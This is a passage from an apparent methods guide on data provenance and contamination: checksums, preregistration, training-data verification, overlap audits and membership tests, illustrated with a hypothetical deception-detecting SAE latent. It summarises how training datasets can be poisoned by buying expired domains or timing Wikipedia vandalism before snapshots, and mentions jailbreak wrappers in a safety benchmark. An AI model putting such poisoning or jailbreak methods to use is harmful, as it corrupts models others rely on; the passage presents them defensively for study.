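A checksum for the corpus leaves most of the experiment unpinned. Even "latent 7,041" means nothing without the exact SAE, since entry 7,041 of another SAE is a different direction. A full manifest for the deception study would have at least these entries:

| Entry | Contents for latent 7,041 | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| File and record checksums | One for each file and one for each of the 500 dialogues | A changed label goes unnoticed, or nobody can find which record changed |
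| Dataset revision | The exact version of any public dataset | The same dataset name leads to different text |
| Generator and prompts | Model version, sampling settings, and full instructions for both kinds of dialogue | Readers can't check whether the instructions differed in more than deception |
| Random seeds | The starting numbers for generation, splitting and SAE training | Nobody can repeat the random choices |
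| Split assignment | Which 400 dialogues are for selection and which 100 for testing | Test dialogues can drift into the selection set |
| Tokenizer | Its version and any rule for cutting long texts | The same words reach the model as different tokens |
| Order of training data | The sequence in which the SAE saw its activations | A rerun may produce different latents |
| Model and SAE | Checksums of both sets of weights, and the layer | The latent's number may point to another direction |

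*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) gives a worked example from a study of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The record lists the exact revision of WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles), the random seed (42) and the tokenizer. It also includes the rule for preparing passages, which was to keep the first 64 tokens of each and drop any that were shorter. The record gives the SAE's full file path because its publisher offers many SAEs for the same model.

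Richards deposited the study's code and results in a public archive, but the archive holds only a pointer in place of one large file. The file is on GitHub, and its checksum is in the study's integrity reports. If the GitHub copy disappeared, a reader could use the checksum to verify another copy but not to recover the file.

Even a good manifest doesn't guarantee exact repetition on every machine. Richards promises identical bits only on the type of Apple hardware used for the study, since other hardware may round numbers differently.

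### Pin the output as well as the recipe

Recording the generator, prompts and seeds may not be enough to let others regenerate a corpus. One example is Kim's corpus of 303,581 Korean questions and answers, all written by Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE-instruct in December 2024. Kim warns that a change to the released version of that model would make exact regeneration impossible. The prompts are also unpublished, and the nearest public code uses different prompts and a different model by default. Anyone who wants to study this corpus therefore needs the released rows.

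The recipe is still worth recording because it can expose problems that are hard to see in the output. For example, a reader of the team's prompts might notice that only the deceptive dialogues were supposed to involve money.

Data collected from the web can change even when nobody regenerates it. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared a 2018 download of one such dataset with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same checksum. Two researchers who cite this dataset by name could be using quite different data.

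Some changes could be malicious. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve new content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a share that earlier work had found sufficient for some attacks. They proposed publishing a SHA-256 value for every image and discarding any download that doesn't match. This blocks the attack but also discards images that have changed harmlessly, such as a resized photograph. In the dataset above, it would have removed 1.8 million images that were still online.

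A checksum also detects changes only if someone compares it with the downloaded file. Only two of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied came with cryptographic hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two never checked them. The maintainers of six others added hashes after the researchers contacted them. For a corpus of 500 dialogues, a simpler solution is for the team to publish the whole file.

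### Freezing the plan

Pinning also works for documents that describe an analysis. In a preregistered study, researchers write down their hypothesis and method before seeing the results, and the dated record shows whether they changed the plan afterwards. For latent 7,041, the team could freeze the latent's number, the test file and the score that would count as success before running the model on the test dialogues, which would prevent them from choosing any of these based on the test results.

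Richards froze a plan to test whether holonomy is larger on planes built from active SAE features. Holonomy here measures how far a pair of reference directions turns when carried around a small loop in activation space. The plan fixed the analysis and required a difference of at least 25%. Richards corrected the plan once, after noticing that a preliminary estimate came from the wrong point in the model. The correction preceded the main data collection and used only passages reserved for pilot work. Before calculating any result, Richards checked that the 2,340 measurements matched the frozen ones byte for byte.

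Planes built from two active features had about 26% less holonomy than planes that paired an active feature with an inactive one, the opposite of what Richards had predicted. The frozen plan makes it harder to suspect that Richards chose the analysis to get this result, but, as Richards makes clear, it does not explain the result. The active pairs were also the most strongly activated ones, so the difference may have nothing to do with meaning. A later check found that distortion in the measuring procedure could account for about 40% of the variation in the difference.

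Frozen material can also contain mistakes. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined developers' claims that compressed models, which store their weights with fewer bits so that they need fewer resources to run, perform as well as the originals. Singh froze a table of 17 such claims, with its checksum, before judging whether the evidence for each was sufficient. One of the quotations did not exist in its source because someone had composed it from a table cell, and the checksum preserved this error.

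The frozen protocol was also ambiguous. It required Singh to judge each claim against a margin of two percentage points, "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". In the first analysis, 1 of 12 claims rested on too few test questions. Singh then treated each source's largest reported difference as its margin, which raised the count to 5, and a separate ruling reduced it to 4. Singh later withdrew this reading of "margin" because no source had stated one, and the final count was 1 of 11. The frozen text left room for interpretation, but freezing it let readers see each change and judge the reasons for it.

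In a related analysis, Singh used published results to compare compressed and original models question by question. Singh included a question only if the full prompt had the same hash in both runs, and dropped a comparison if fewer than 99% of the shared questions passed. A study comparing two SAEs could use the same rule to confirm that both received the same texts.

Singh recalculated ten comparisons with new code, and all 262 values matched. But the check exposed two faults in how the original program gathered data. When the newest run failed the hash check, the program didn't try earlier runs, although the protocol required it to. It also couldn't read some newer result files. Fixing both faults raised the number of comparisons from 1,254 to 1,807. The missing comparisons were not a random sample, because the first fault removed models that people had later retested. Checksums on the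 original results would have matched despite both faults.

### Matching hashes that were not copies

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used hashes to look for leakage between two stages of a study. The study tested whether small models that write code do better when they see their own failed program, the results of testing it, or neither. After an exploratory run suggested some effects, İşcan preregistered a second run on the same tasks with entirely new outputs. A program compared the hash of each output and its prompt with those from the first run to catch old outputs in the new data.

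The audit found 28 matching output-prompt pairs, which appeared in 34 of the 7,000 new records. Under the frozen rules, the new records therefore failed the audit. İşcan investigated before changing any code and found that no record shared a seed with the earlier run. Some prompts were identical by design, because both runs used the same tasks and the same failed programs. The matches probably arose because a model given the same prompt sometimes wrote the same program twice.

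İşcan then amended the rules. Matching outputs would still count as a warning, but only a reused seed or an inconsistency in a record's origin would cause the audit to fail. The new version had to pass five tests, one of which planted a record with a copied seed and required the audit to fail. The original failure stayed on file beside the amended verdict.

This seems a reasonable way to handle a false alarm, but it depends on trusting the study's own logs. İşcan relaxed the rule after the results were available, and the preregistration was internal and dated only by version-control software. Regenerating the 34 outputs from their recorded seeds would have been a more direct test.

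A hash match shows that two texts are identical, but not whether one was copied from the other. The absence of a match is only weak evidence that they are independent. In the example of Dana's rent, changing Friday to Tuesday gives the dialogue an unrelated checksum, and dialogues that share only a template or a character won't match either.

A checksum also doesn't show that the data were clean when someone pinned them. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles, and volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when the snapshot would reach each article and vandalise the article just beforehand, leaving volunteers little time to remove the edit. They estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. A matching checksum would show only that a copy was identical to the pinned snapshot, including any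 vandalism.

### Was the model trained on the pinned file?

A developer can publish a dataset with a valid checksum and train the model on different data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explores ways to catch this without repeating the whole training run. In its scheme, the developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training).

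A dishonest developer might try to invent a training history that ends at the real model. For example, it could choose starting weights close to the final ones, or arrange the data to push the weights in a convenient direction. Choi and colleagues block both tricks by computing the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a random number the developer picks. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated order, so a developer who declares a false dataset also commits to an order that the real checkpoints won't match.

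To test the fit, the verifier uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measured memorisation of an example d by a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it. Testing 1% of the examples added about 1.3% to the cost of training, and the verifier could retrain suspicious stretches to see whether they led to the reported weights.

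The method is weakest at detecting undeclared training data, which matters most for contamination. A verifier can't measure memorisation of undeclared data without knowing what it is. Retraining a stretch of training can reveal an addition, but Choi and colleagues say a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches could escape detection. A hundred test dialogues would be a very small addition, so they could be missed.

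Models tend to remember recent training examples better than earlier ones, which can also show where a model came from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a developer takes examples from a training run and checks whether another model predicts the later ones better. If the run shuffled its data, an independent model should show no such trend. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability that an independent model would show so strong a trend was at most about one in 100 million.

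This is a good reason to record the order of training data as well as its contents. A team could use the test to confirm that its chat model descends from a base model with public training data, but the team would still not know what other data the chat model was fine-tuned on.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a hash of the data at every training step, with compact fingerprints of the model's weights before and after. Each record incorporates the previous one, so nobody can alter an early record without breaking the chain. The system replays randomly chosen steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. A verifier can then check whether a particular text was in the training data, or confirm that it was absent. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

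Random replay is much better at catching repeated cheating than a single falsified step. If the system replayed 1% of steps, replay alone would have less than a 1% chance of catching nothing when a developer falsified 500 steps, but a 99% chance when the developer falsified only one. One step could hold all 100 test dialogues, although training on them once would probably have little effect on the model. The practical version of the system also runs a disguised program on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer can't forge or modify it.

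These methods require the developer to share data or records. *ZKPROV* (2025) keeps the data secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The proof links a model to a specific authenticated dataset without revealing the dataset's contents.

The team studying latent 7,041 probably can't obtain such evidence for a chat model that someone else trained, but it can keep a complete record for its own SAE and publish the activations and their order. A sceptic could then retrain the SAE, which usually takes far less compute than retraining the language model, and see whether a similar latent appears.

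## How is overlap measured when both sets of data can be read?

The team studying latent 7,041 can read its selection dialogues, test dialogues and SAE training texts, so it can search any two of these sets for shared material. The result of such a search, called an overlap audit, depends on what counts as a match. Accepting similar text as well as identical text catches rewritten copies but also flags many items that nobody copied.

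If the selection set contains the sentence "Mara told the clerk that the box was empty", the test set might contain the same sentence with "safe" instead of "box", or with "full" instead of "empty". It might also contain a paraphrase, such as "Mara assured the shop assistant there was nothing in the box". No single method handles all of these cases well.

### Identical copies

The simplest audit computes a checksum for every item and looks for values that occur in both sets. This is fast even for huge corpora, but it misses every altered version of Mara's sentence.

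An audit of sound recordings shows how much exact matching can miss. In *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, Wu (2027) examined four public collections of babies' cries used to train models that guess why a baby is crying. Exact matching initially found 1,247 duplicate files, partly because one collection was a repackaged version of another. Wu removed them and split the remaining 1,496 clips into training, validation and test sets. A second check found no identical files across the three sets.

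Wu then compared the clips using acoustic fingerprints (short codes computed from the sound), embeddings and waveforms. In one collection, 13 pairs of training and test clips had identical waveforms but different checksums, because someone had exported the same recording twice. In another, five pairs were slices of one long recording, shifted by a second or two. Altogether, Wu flagged 65 of the 232 test clips. Some may not be copies, since the evidence for eight came from fingerprints alone.

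Text datasets can contain near-duplicates. For example, someone might save a dialogue again with different quotation marks, or cut two overlapping excerpts from one long story. Normalising the text before hashing helps match the two copies of the dialogue, but not the excerpts.

### Shared phrases

To find partial copies, an auditor can break two texts into n-grams and count the ones they share. Mara's sentence has nine words and therefore seven trigrams, or runs of three words, from "Mara told the" to "box was empty". Replacing "box" with "safe" changes the three trigrams that contained "box" and leaves the other four intact.

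Two formulas turn such counts into a score. If A is the set of n-grams in the test item and B is the set in the other text, then

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

containment = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of n-grams in both sets, and |A ∪ B| is the number in at least one of them. The "box" and "safe" sentences share 4 of their 10 distinct trigrams, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.4. Their containment is 4/7, or about 0.57.

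The scores differ most when one text is much longer than the other. Suppose a 500-word page in the SAE's training data contains Mara's exact sentence, and no trigram on the page repeats. The containment of the sentence is 1.0, but the Jaccard similarity is 7/498, or about 0.01. Containment is therefore better for finding a short test item inside a long document, while Jaccard similarity suits items of similar length.

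Both scores treat all words as equally important. The sentence ending "the box was full" shares six of its seven trigrams with the original, so it looks like a closer copy than the sentence about the safe. But if the box really was empty, Mara is honest in the original and lying in the new version. Controlled corpora often include such pairs on purpose, because two sentences that differ by one word but have different labels are a good test of a feature. An overlap audit will flag these pairs, and deleting them all would ruin the design.

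Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, found that some overlap rules removed too much training data for a small model that flags unsafe requests to chatbots in Russian and English. Their training corpus pairs many harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject. They compared candidate training items with four of their own test sets and discarded those that overlapped too much. A rule based on runs of four characters discarded 92% to 96% of the candidates, presumably because most texts in a language share runs that short. They replaced it with a rule based on word trigrams, but strict near-matching still removed too many of the harmless examples in these pairs. In the stage that supplied most of the corpus, they therefore deleted only exact copies of messages with at least 40 characters and flagged near matches for review.

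After training the model, Oblakov and colleagues scanned all 736,803 texts in the corpus for material from nearly every benchmark they had used. An item counted as overlapping if it matched exactly or if its containment passed a threshold. Four benchmarks had substantial overlap, from 3.2% to 27.1% of their items. One of them, Aegis-2.0, was among the four sets they had filtered against, so the lenient filter had failed to remove a substantial amount of overlap.

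In the attack set of another benchmark, S-Eval, 10.0% of the items overlapped with the corpus. All the overlapping items used one type of attack, which surrounds a harmful request with a standard passage meant to make a chatbot comply. The corpus contained these passages word for word, so the model had been trained on them, but not necessarily on the requests they surrounded. Deceptive dialogues written from a few templates could overlap in the same way.

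Oblakov and colleagues also tested their scan by putting test items back into the corpus. The scan gave these items a containment of 1.0, and copies with 20% of the text cut off scored at least 0.70. Planted copies take little effort to add, and every audit should probably include them, but they only show that the scan can find the kinds of alteration the auditor thought to plant.

### MinHash

Comparing every pair of texts takes too long in a large corpus, since a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons by reducing each text to a short list of numbers. A hash function turns every trigram in a text into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest. It does this with, say, 128 different hash functions, which gives each text 128 numbers.

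For any one hash function, the probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Every trigram in the combined set is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the two texts' smallest numbers match only if both texts contain that trigram. The fraction of the 128 numbers that match therefore estimates the texts' Jaccard similarity.

The program then divides each list into bands. With 32 bands of 4 numbers (usually called rows), it pairs two texts for closer inspection if they agree on all four numbers in at least one band. Texts with the same band can be found by sorting, without comparing every pair. For b bands of r rows and a Jaccard similarity of J, the chance of pairing two texts is

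P = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

At a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, 32 bands of 4 rows pair two texts almost every time. The "box" and "safe" sentences have a similarity of 0.4, so their probability of being paired is only about 0.56. Using 16 bands of 8 rows would lower that to about 0.01 and still catch 95% of pairs at 0.8. That setting would hardly ever find the altered sentence, but it would suit someone who wants to remove near-identical web pages without inspecting thousands of loosely related ones.

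MinHash misses the same kinds of overlap as Jaccard similarity, and it also misses some pairs by chance. It would almost certainly miss Mara's sentence inside the 500-word page.

### The longest shared run

Another measure is the longest run of consecutive words that two texts share. It helps detect copied passages, because people rarely write the same twenty words in a row independently. But changing one word breaks the run. Replacing "box" with "safe" leaves a shared run of six words, and a rewriter could keep every run short by changing one word in each phrase.

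Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, used both runs and n-grams to check whether a generator had copied private records. They wanted to publish invented notes that resembled social workers' notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 3,137 notes about 87 fictional clients, using examples from a pool of 146 real notes as a guide to style. The researchers had removed names and other identifying details from these examples but still did not want the generator to copy their wording.

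The longest run that any invented note shared with the examples in its prompt was 8 tokens. Lin and colleagues then compared the invented notes with all 63,142 real ones. Of 210,039 different 10-grams in the invented notes, 13 also occurred in the real notes, and inspection showed that all 13 were stock professional phrases.

The inspection matters more than the small fraction because a single copied passage of 22 words contains thirteen 10-grams, so the same count could have come from one sentence in a client's record. A second set of 162 notes, which GPT-5.2 wrote without any examples, shared none of its 10,419 10-grams with the real notes. At the first set's rate, we would expect fewer than one match in a sample of that size, so this result doesn't show that leaving out the examples reduced copying.

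The results for Mara's sentence show how differently these methods rank the same three alterations:

| Test sentence | Shared trigrams | Jaccard similarity | Containment | Longest shared run | Chance of pairing by MinHash (32 bands of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mara told the clerk that the safe was empty" | 4 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6 words | 0.56 |
| "Mara told the clerk that the box was full" | 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 8 words | Nearly 1 |
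| "Mara assured the shop assistant there was nothing in the box" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 words | 0 |

The paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original and gets the lowest scores. The sentence with the opposite meaning gets the highest.

### Thresholds for short texts

Developers of large models choose thresholds with web documents in mind. For example, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4's training data, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3 (Liu, 2025, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*).

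Mara's sentence is 42 characters long, so a 50-character rule would miss even an exact copy unless it has an exception for short items. The sentence has nine words and therefore two 8-grams. Both include the word "box", so changing that word leaves no shared 8-gram. The sentence is too short for a test of shared 13-grams, another common choice for web text.

Jaccard similarity has the same problem. Changing one word in the middle of a text changes n of its n-grams, so if the text has N different n-grams, the similarity between the two versions is (N − n)/(N + n). With trigrams, one changed word lowers the similarity to 0.99 in a 500-word page, but to below 0.8 in any text shorter than 29 words.

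Copies of longer dialogues are easier to detect only if few words change. If a generator reuses a 200-word dialogue but replaces ten words spread evenly through it, the similarity falls to about 0.74. Swapping the names, the place and the sum of money could easily change that many words. A threshold that works well for web pages can therefore miss most copies in a set of short synthetic items.

Lowering the threshold finds more copies but also more coincidental matches. Oblakov and colleagues' main scan tested short items only for exact matches. They ran a second scan on items of five words or more and found 11 items in one test set with a containment of at least 0.7. All 11 were standard greetings or filler text, so the first scan had missed nothing important in that set.

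The team with latent 7,041 could choose its threshold in much the same way. It could plant altered copies of its own dialogues, lower the threshold until the scan found nearly all of them, and then read whatever else the scan flagged. With 100 test dialogues, this would take an afternoon. The team could also replace names and objects with placeholders before comparing, so that "box" and "safe" no longer count as a difference.

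### Comparing meanings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The auditor compares the vectors using cosine similarity and flags pairs that score above a cut-off. This has a good chance of finding the paraphrase about the shop assistant. However, embeddings also reflect subject and wording, so "the box was full" may well score higher than the paraphrase. The right cut-off depends on the embedding model, since some models produce high scores even for unrelated texts.

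Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkRetrieve*, used embeddings to clean a collection of solved maths problems that their system shows to a language model while it works on a new one. If the collection had included the test questions, the model could have copied the answers. Singh and colleagues therefore removed exact matches, and then every problem with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to a test question. They computed the similarity on each question and its solution together. Of about 600,000 candidates, 309,609 remained.

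After filtering, the highest similarity Singh and colleagues found between a test question and a remaining problem was 0.898. They treat this as confirmation that the collection has no near-duplicates of the test questions. It is weak evidence for that, and mainly shows that the filter ran, because the filter had already deleted everything above 0.90. The 0.898 comes from a slightly different measure, which compares the questions without their solutions, but it uses the same embedding model, and the filter's own measure gave almost the same maximum, 0.897.

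The scores also cluster near the cut-off. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the average similarity between a test question and its closest remaining problem was about 0.87. The gap between an ordinary neighbour and a deleted one was therefore less than 0.04, and a cut-off of 0.88 or 0.92 might have given a noticeably different collection.

Singh and colleagues have better evidence from another experiment, which tests directly whether the model copies answers and doesn't depend on the embedding cut-off. For each test question in a set of hard problems, they blocked every solved problem with the same final answer, between 200 and about 6,000 at a time. The model's accuracy did not fall, so it was probably not copying answers.

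A comparison group can also remove the need for a cut-off. Lin and colleagues used embeddings to test whether the real notes in the prompts were closer to the invented notes than other real notes were. Closeness distinguished the two groups of real notes with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. This gave little reason to think that the generator had closely paraphrased its examples, although it would not rule out a few isolated cases.

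A language model can also judge whether one item is a rewrite of another. The auditor can give it a definition that suits the study, for example that two dialogues match if the speaker tells essentially the same lie for the same reason. The model could count the paraphrase about the shop assistant as a match and reject the sentence in which the box is full.

The number of judgements required limits this approach. Comparing 400 selection dialogues with 100 test dialogues takes 40,000 judgements, which is manageable, but comparing the 500 questions in MATH-500 with Singh and colleagues' collection would take about 155 million. With a large corpus, the auditor can use embeddings to shortlist the closest items and have the judge compare only those, but any copy the embeddings miss will not reach the judge. The judge's answers may also change with the wording of its instructions. The team should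 test it on pairs that people have already labelled, including some with the same plot and opposite meanings.

### Rephrased questions and other leaks without copied text

A paraphrase leak occurs when the training set contains a test item in different words. Generated training data makes such leaks more likely, because people often produce new problems by asking a model to rewrite existing ones.

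Singh and colleagues found several near-paraphrases of test questions among their synthetic maths problems. One test question describes a square and a regular heptagon that share a side, and asks for the size of an angle. A synthetic problem, with a similarity of 0.956, describes the same figure in the same words but asks for the "exterior" angle. In another pair, with a similarity of 0.953, the main difference was a cosine curve in place of a sine curve. A model trained on a worked solution to either synthetic problem could have reused most of the steps on the matching test question.

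These are fairly easy cases, since the two heptagon questions share a run of 22 words. A 13-gram test would have found the match, but a checksum would not. Heavier rewriting is harder to detect, and translation is an extreme example. Oblakov and colleagues tested their model on attacks in Russian and on their English translations. Their scan found overlap with the training corpus in 27.1% of the Russian items but only 0.07% of the English ones. They point out that the lower figure doesn't make the English test independent of the training data.

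In some benchmarks, the training set already contains paraphrases of test questions. Singh and colleagues also tested their system on SciQ, a set of science questions, using SciQ's own training questions as the solved examples. They acknowledge that the training and test questions overlap substantially in paraphrased form and that they did not filter them. Their system gained between 0.6 and 2.1 percentage points over the standard way of making a model think longer. Some of that gain may have come from solved examples that paraphrased the test questions.

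Test data can also leak without being rewritten. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables to predict values in new ones. They searched the training tables for material from the tests on which the model had done best. Some of the leaks they found were complete copies of test data. Removing duplicate rows can miss even complete copies, because the same data may appear in another table under different column names.

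Gorla and Puduppully also looked for associations that would reveal an answer. For example, a model that has memorised which dates fell on which weekdays can fill in the weekday column of a table it has never seen, and comparing rows would not find this leak. They concentrated on the best results, so their search doesn't show how common leaks were across all 165 datasets in the study.

A repeated plot, such as the dialogues about tenants, matters for latent 7,041 only if it predicts the label. If the tenant lies in half of the versions in the selection set and half of those in the test set, the plot gives the latent no advantage. An audit of paraphrases should therefore record the labels of the matching items as well as the number of matches.

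### When does a text count as training data?

Two experiments by Liu and six colleagues cast doubt on using shared n-grams to decide whether a text was in a training set. They define a text as a member of a training set if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the set. Which texts qualify depends heavily on n. With trigrams, Mara's sentence would belong to almost any large English corpus, since somebody has surely written "the box was" before. If n equals the length of the text, only an exact copy counts.

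In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model and collected texts that it could complete verbatim from their opening words. They deleted those texts from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them. When they instead deleted everything that shared an n-gram with the texts, the figure fell to about 1%.

Most of the difference came from near-copies that remained after exact copies were deleted. Other texts were predictable. For example, a model that reads "Part I, Part II, Part III" can continue with "Part IV" without having seen that list.

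The second experiment used a news sentence about an Olympic sprint that the model had not seen. The researchers made altered versions by randomly changing capitalization and replacing some tokens with unrelated ones, until no version shared an n-gram with the original. After a few steps of training on these versions, the model could complete the original sentence word for word, even though the sentence was not in the training data by the n-gram definition.

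The second result comes from a deliberate attack, so it isn't evidence that such leaks often happen by accident. In the first, strict n-gram filtering still prevented nearly all of the completions. N-gram overlap seems to be a good practical filter, but it is a poor definition of what a model has learned from.

Liu argues that the definition of overlap should match the consequences people care about. In a copyright dispute, the concern might be whether the model can reproduce an article, while for a feature claim it is whether shared material helps the feature separate the test texts. The team could reasonably count two dialogues with the same plot and label as overlapping even if they share no trigram, and ignore a greeting that appears equally often in deceptive and honest dialogues.

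### Removing the copies and scoring again

Once an audit has found copies, the usual next step is to remove them from the test set and recompute the score. If a fraction p of the items are copies, the reported accuracy is

reported accuracy = p × accuracy on copies + (1 − p) × accuracy on the rest

Suppose 30% of the test items are copies of training items and the model answers all of them correctly, but its accuracy on the rest is 0.70. The reported accuracy is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.79, which overestimates its accuracy on new items by nine points.

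AUROC has to be fully recalculated because it compares pairs of texts. If 30% of the deceptive dialogues and 30% of the honest ones were copies, only 49% of the pairs would contain no copies. The smaller test set would also make the score noisier, raising its standard deviation for a latent unrelated to deception from about 0.058 with 50 dialogues in each class to about 0.07 with 35.

Wu's results show that score changes can be hard to interpret when test sets are small. After removing the 65 flagged clips, Wu recalculated the scores of models trained and tested on the same collection. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.072 to a rise of 0.015. The largest fall, from 0.521 to 0.449, followed the removal of eight clips, so it could reflect either leakage or the loss of a few easy examples. Wu's broader finding, that models trained on one collection usually do worse on another, still held after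 the removal.

Oblakov and colleagues rescored their model on the overlapping benchmarks and saw mostly small changes:

| Benchmark | Items with overlap | Score on all items | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | 0.999 (share of attacks flagged) | Changed by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis-2.0 requests | 21.3% | 0.823 (F1) | 0.823 without exact copies; 0.809 with the strictest cut |
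| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | 0.806 (share of attacks flagged) | 0.784 |

The stable score on the Russian attacks is not reassuring. The model missed only 4 of 4,417 attacks, so removing the overlapping ones could not have changed its score much. The corpus also drew on the same source as the benchmark, and the remaining attacks may resemble training items in ways that the scan could not detect. Oblakov and colleagues warn against treating 0.999 as an estimate of how the model would do on new attacks.

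The results for Aegis-2.0 cover more than one definition of a copy. This is good practice because it lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the threshold, which it hardly does here.

The S-Eval result is harder to interpret. The model flagged 99.6% of the attacks in the removed category and 78.4% of the others. It may have done better on the removed attacks because it had seen their standard passages in training. But those passages may also be unusually easy to recognise, in which case removing the attacks also made the test harder. If a similar model that had never trained on the passages also did much better on the removed attacks, they were probably just easier. Oblakov and colleagues didn't make this comparison, because they rescored only their own model.

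The team studying latent 7,041 can avoid this problem if the overlap is between its selection and test sets. It can delete the matching dialogues from the selection set instead of the test set, then repeat the search for the best latent. The scores from before and after the deletion would then come from the same 100 test dialogues, so a difference in difficulty could not explain a drop. The same approach works for the SAE's training texts if the team can retrain the SAE. It is rarely possible for the chat model, because the team would have to retrain it without the copied text.

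## What can be inferred when the training data cannot be read?

The team studying latent 7,041 can search its own files for overlap, but it usually can't search the chat model's training data. Google, Alibaba and Meta release the weights of their Gemma, Qwen and Llama models without fully disclosing what they were trained on. Generating new dialogues with another model doesn't remove the problem, because that model probably learned from many of the same web pages as the chat model. If its deceptive dialogues draw on famous scams and its honest ones don't, latent 7,041 may still be detecting familiarity rather than deception.

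Researchers use membership tests to judge, from a model's behaviour alone, whether a text was in its training data.

### Three signs that a model remembers a text

The most common tests use the model's loss. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. But a polite, formulaic email has a low loss even if the model has never seen it. Some versions of the test try to correct for this by taking the text's compressed size into account, by averaging over only the least likely tokens, or by comparing the text with slightly altered copies. All of them need the model's token probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal.

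Another test uses the order of the items in a published benchmark. A model that trained on the whole benchmark file may have learned which question follows which. The auditor measures the probability that the model assigns to the file in its original order and in, for example, 99 random orders. If the original order was arbitrary and the model never saw the file, the original has a 1% chance of ranking first. This test needs no unseen texts for comparison, but it can miss items that the model saw separately or in a different order. It does not apply to the team's new dialogues, which have no published order.

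The auditor can also withhold part of an item and ask the model to complete it. *Task Contamination* (2023) did this with Spider, a benchmark of database questions. The prompts left out the names of the tables and fields, so a model that produced exactly the right names had probably seen them before. Models that produced more exact matches also answered more questions correctly (correlation 0.88). The correlation doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from memory, because newer models may be both better at the task and more exposed to it.

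Completion works less well for classification tasks because a model may reproduce a film review from memory without having been trained on the label a benchmark attached to it. For latent 7,041, however, unequal familiarity could distort the test even if the labels were absent from the training data.

The tests produce different kinds of evidence. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), which collected reports of contaminated benchmarks, warns that results from different methods are hard to compare.

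### Seen and unseen text from the same source

A low loss means little without a comparison, so most loss-based tests compare suspect texts with texts the model can't have seen. The two groups must come from the same source. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cut-off as seen texts and articles from after it as unseen texts. Researchers later found that dates and other clues showed which group an article belonged to, so a method could do well on WikiMIA without detecting whether the model remembered the articles.

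To check for such clues, an auditor can train a classifier on the raw text alone, without the audited model's output. If the classifier can separate the seen texts from the unseen ones, a difference in loss between the two groups may also reflect their content. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, applied this check to six comparisons in which the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. All six failed, because the classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.95. When they instead split one collection at random, the classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

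In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) applied three published audit methods to 25 models, in 335 cases where they knew the right answer. Only 201 outcomes (60%) were correct.

One of the methods, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several loss-based scores to test whether a model was trained on a suspect set, using an unseen set that was not in the training data for comparison. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on models trained on the Pile, a public corpus with randomly separated training and test texts. Zarzecki and colleagues then tried it on OLMo 2, a family of models with documented training data. It correctly flagged GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the models had trained on, but it also flagged the training questions of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, which they had not trained on. The researchers had used each benchmark's test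 questions as the unseen set, and these may differ from the training questions in difficulty or style.

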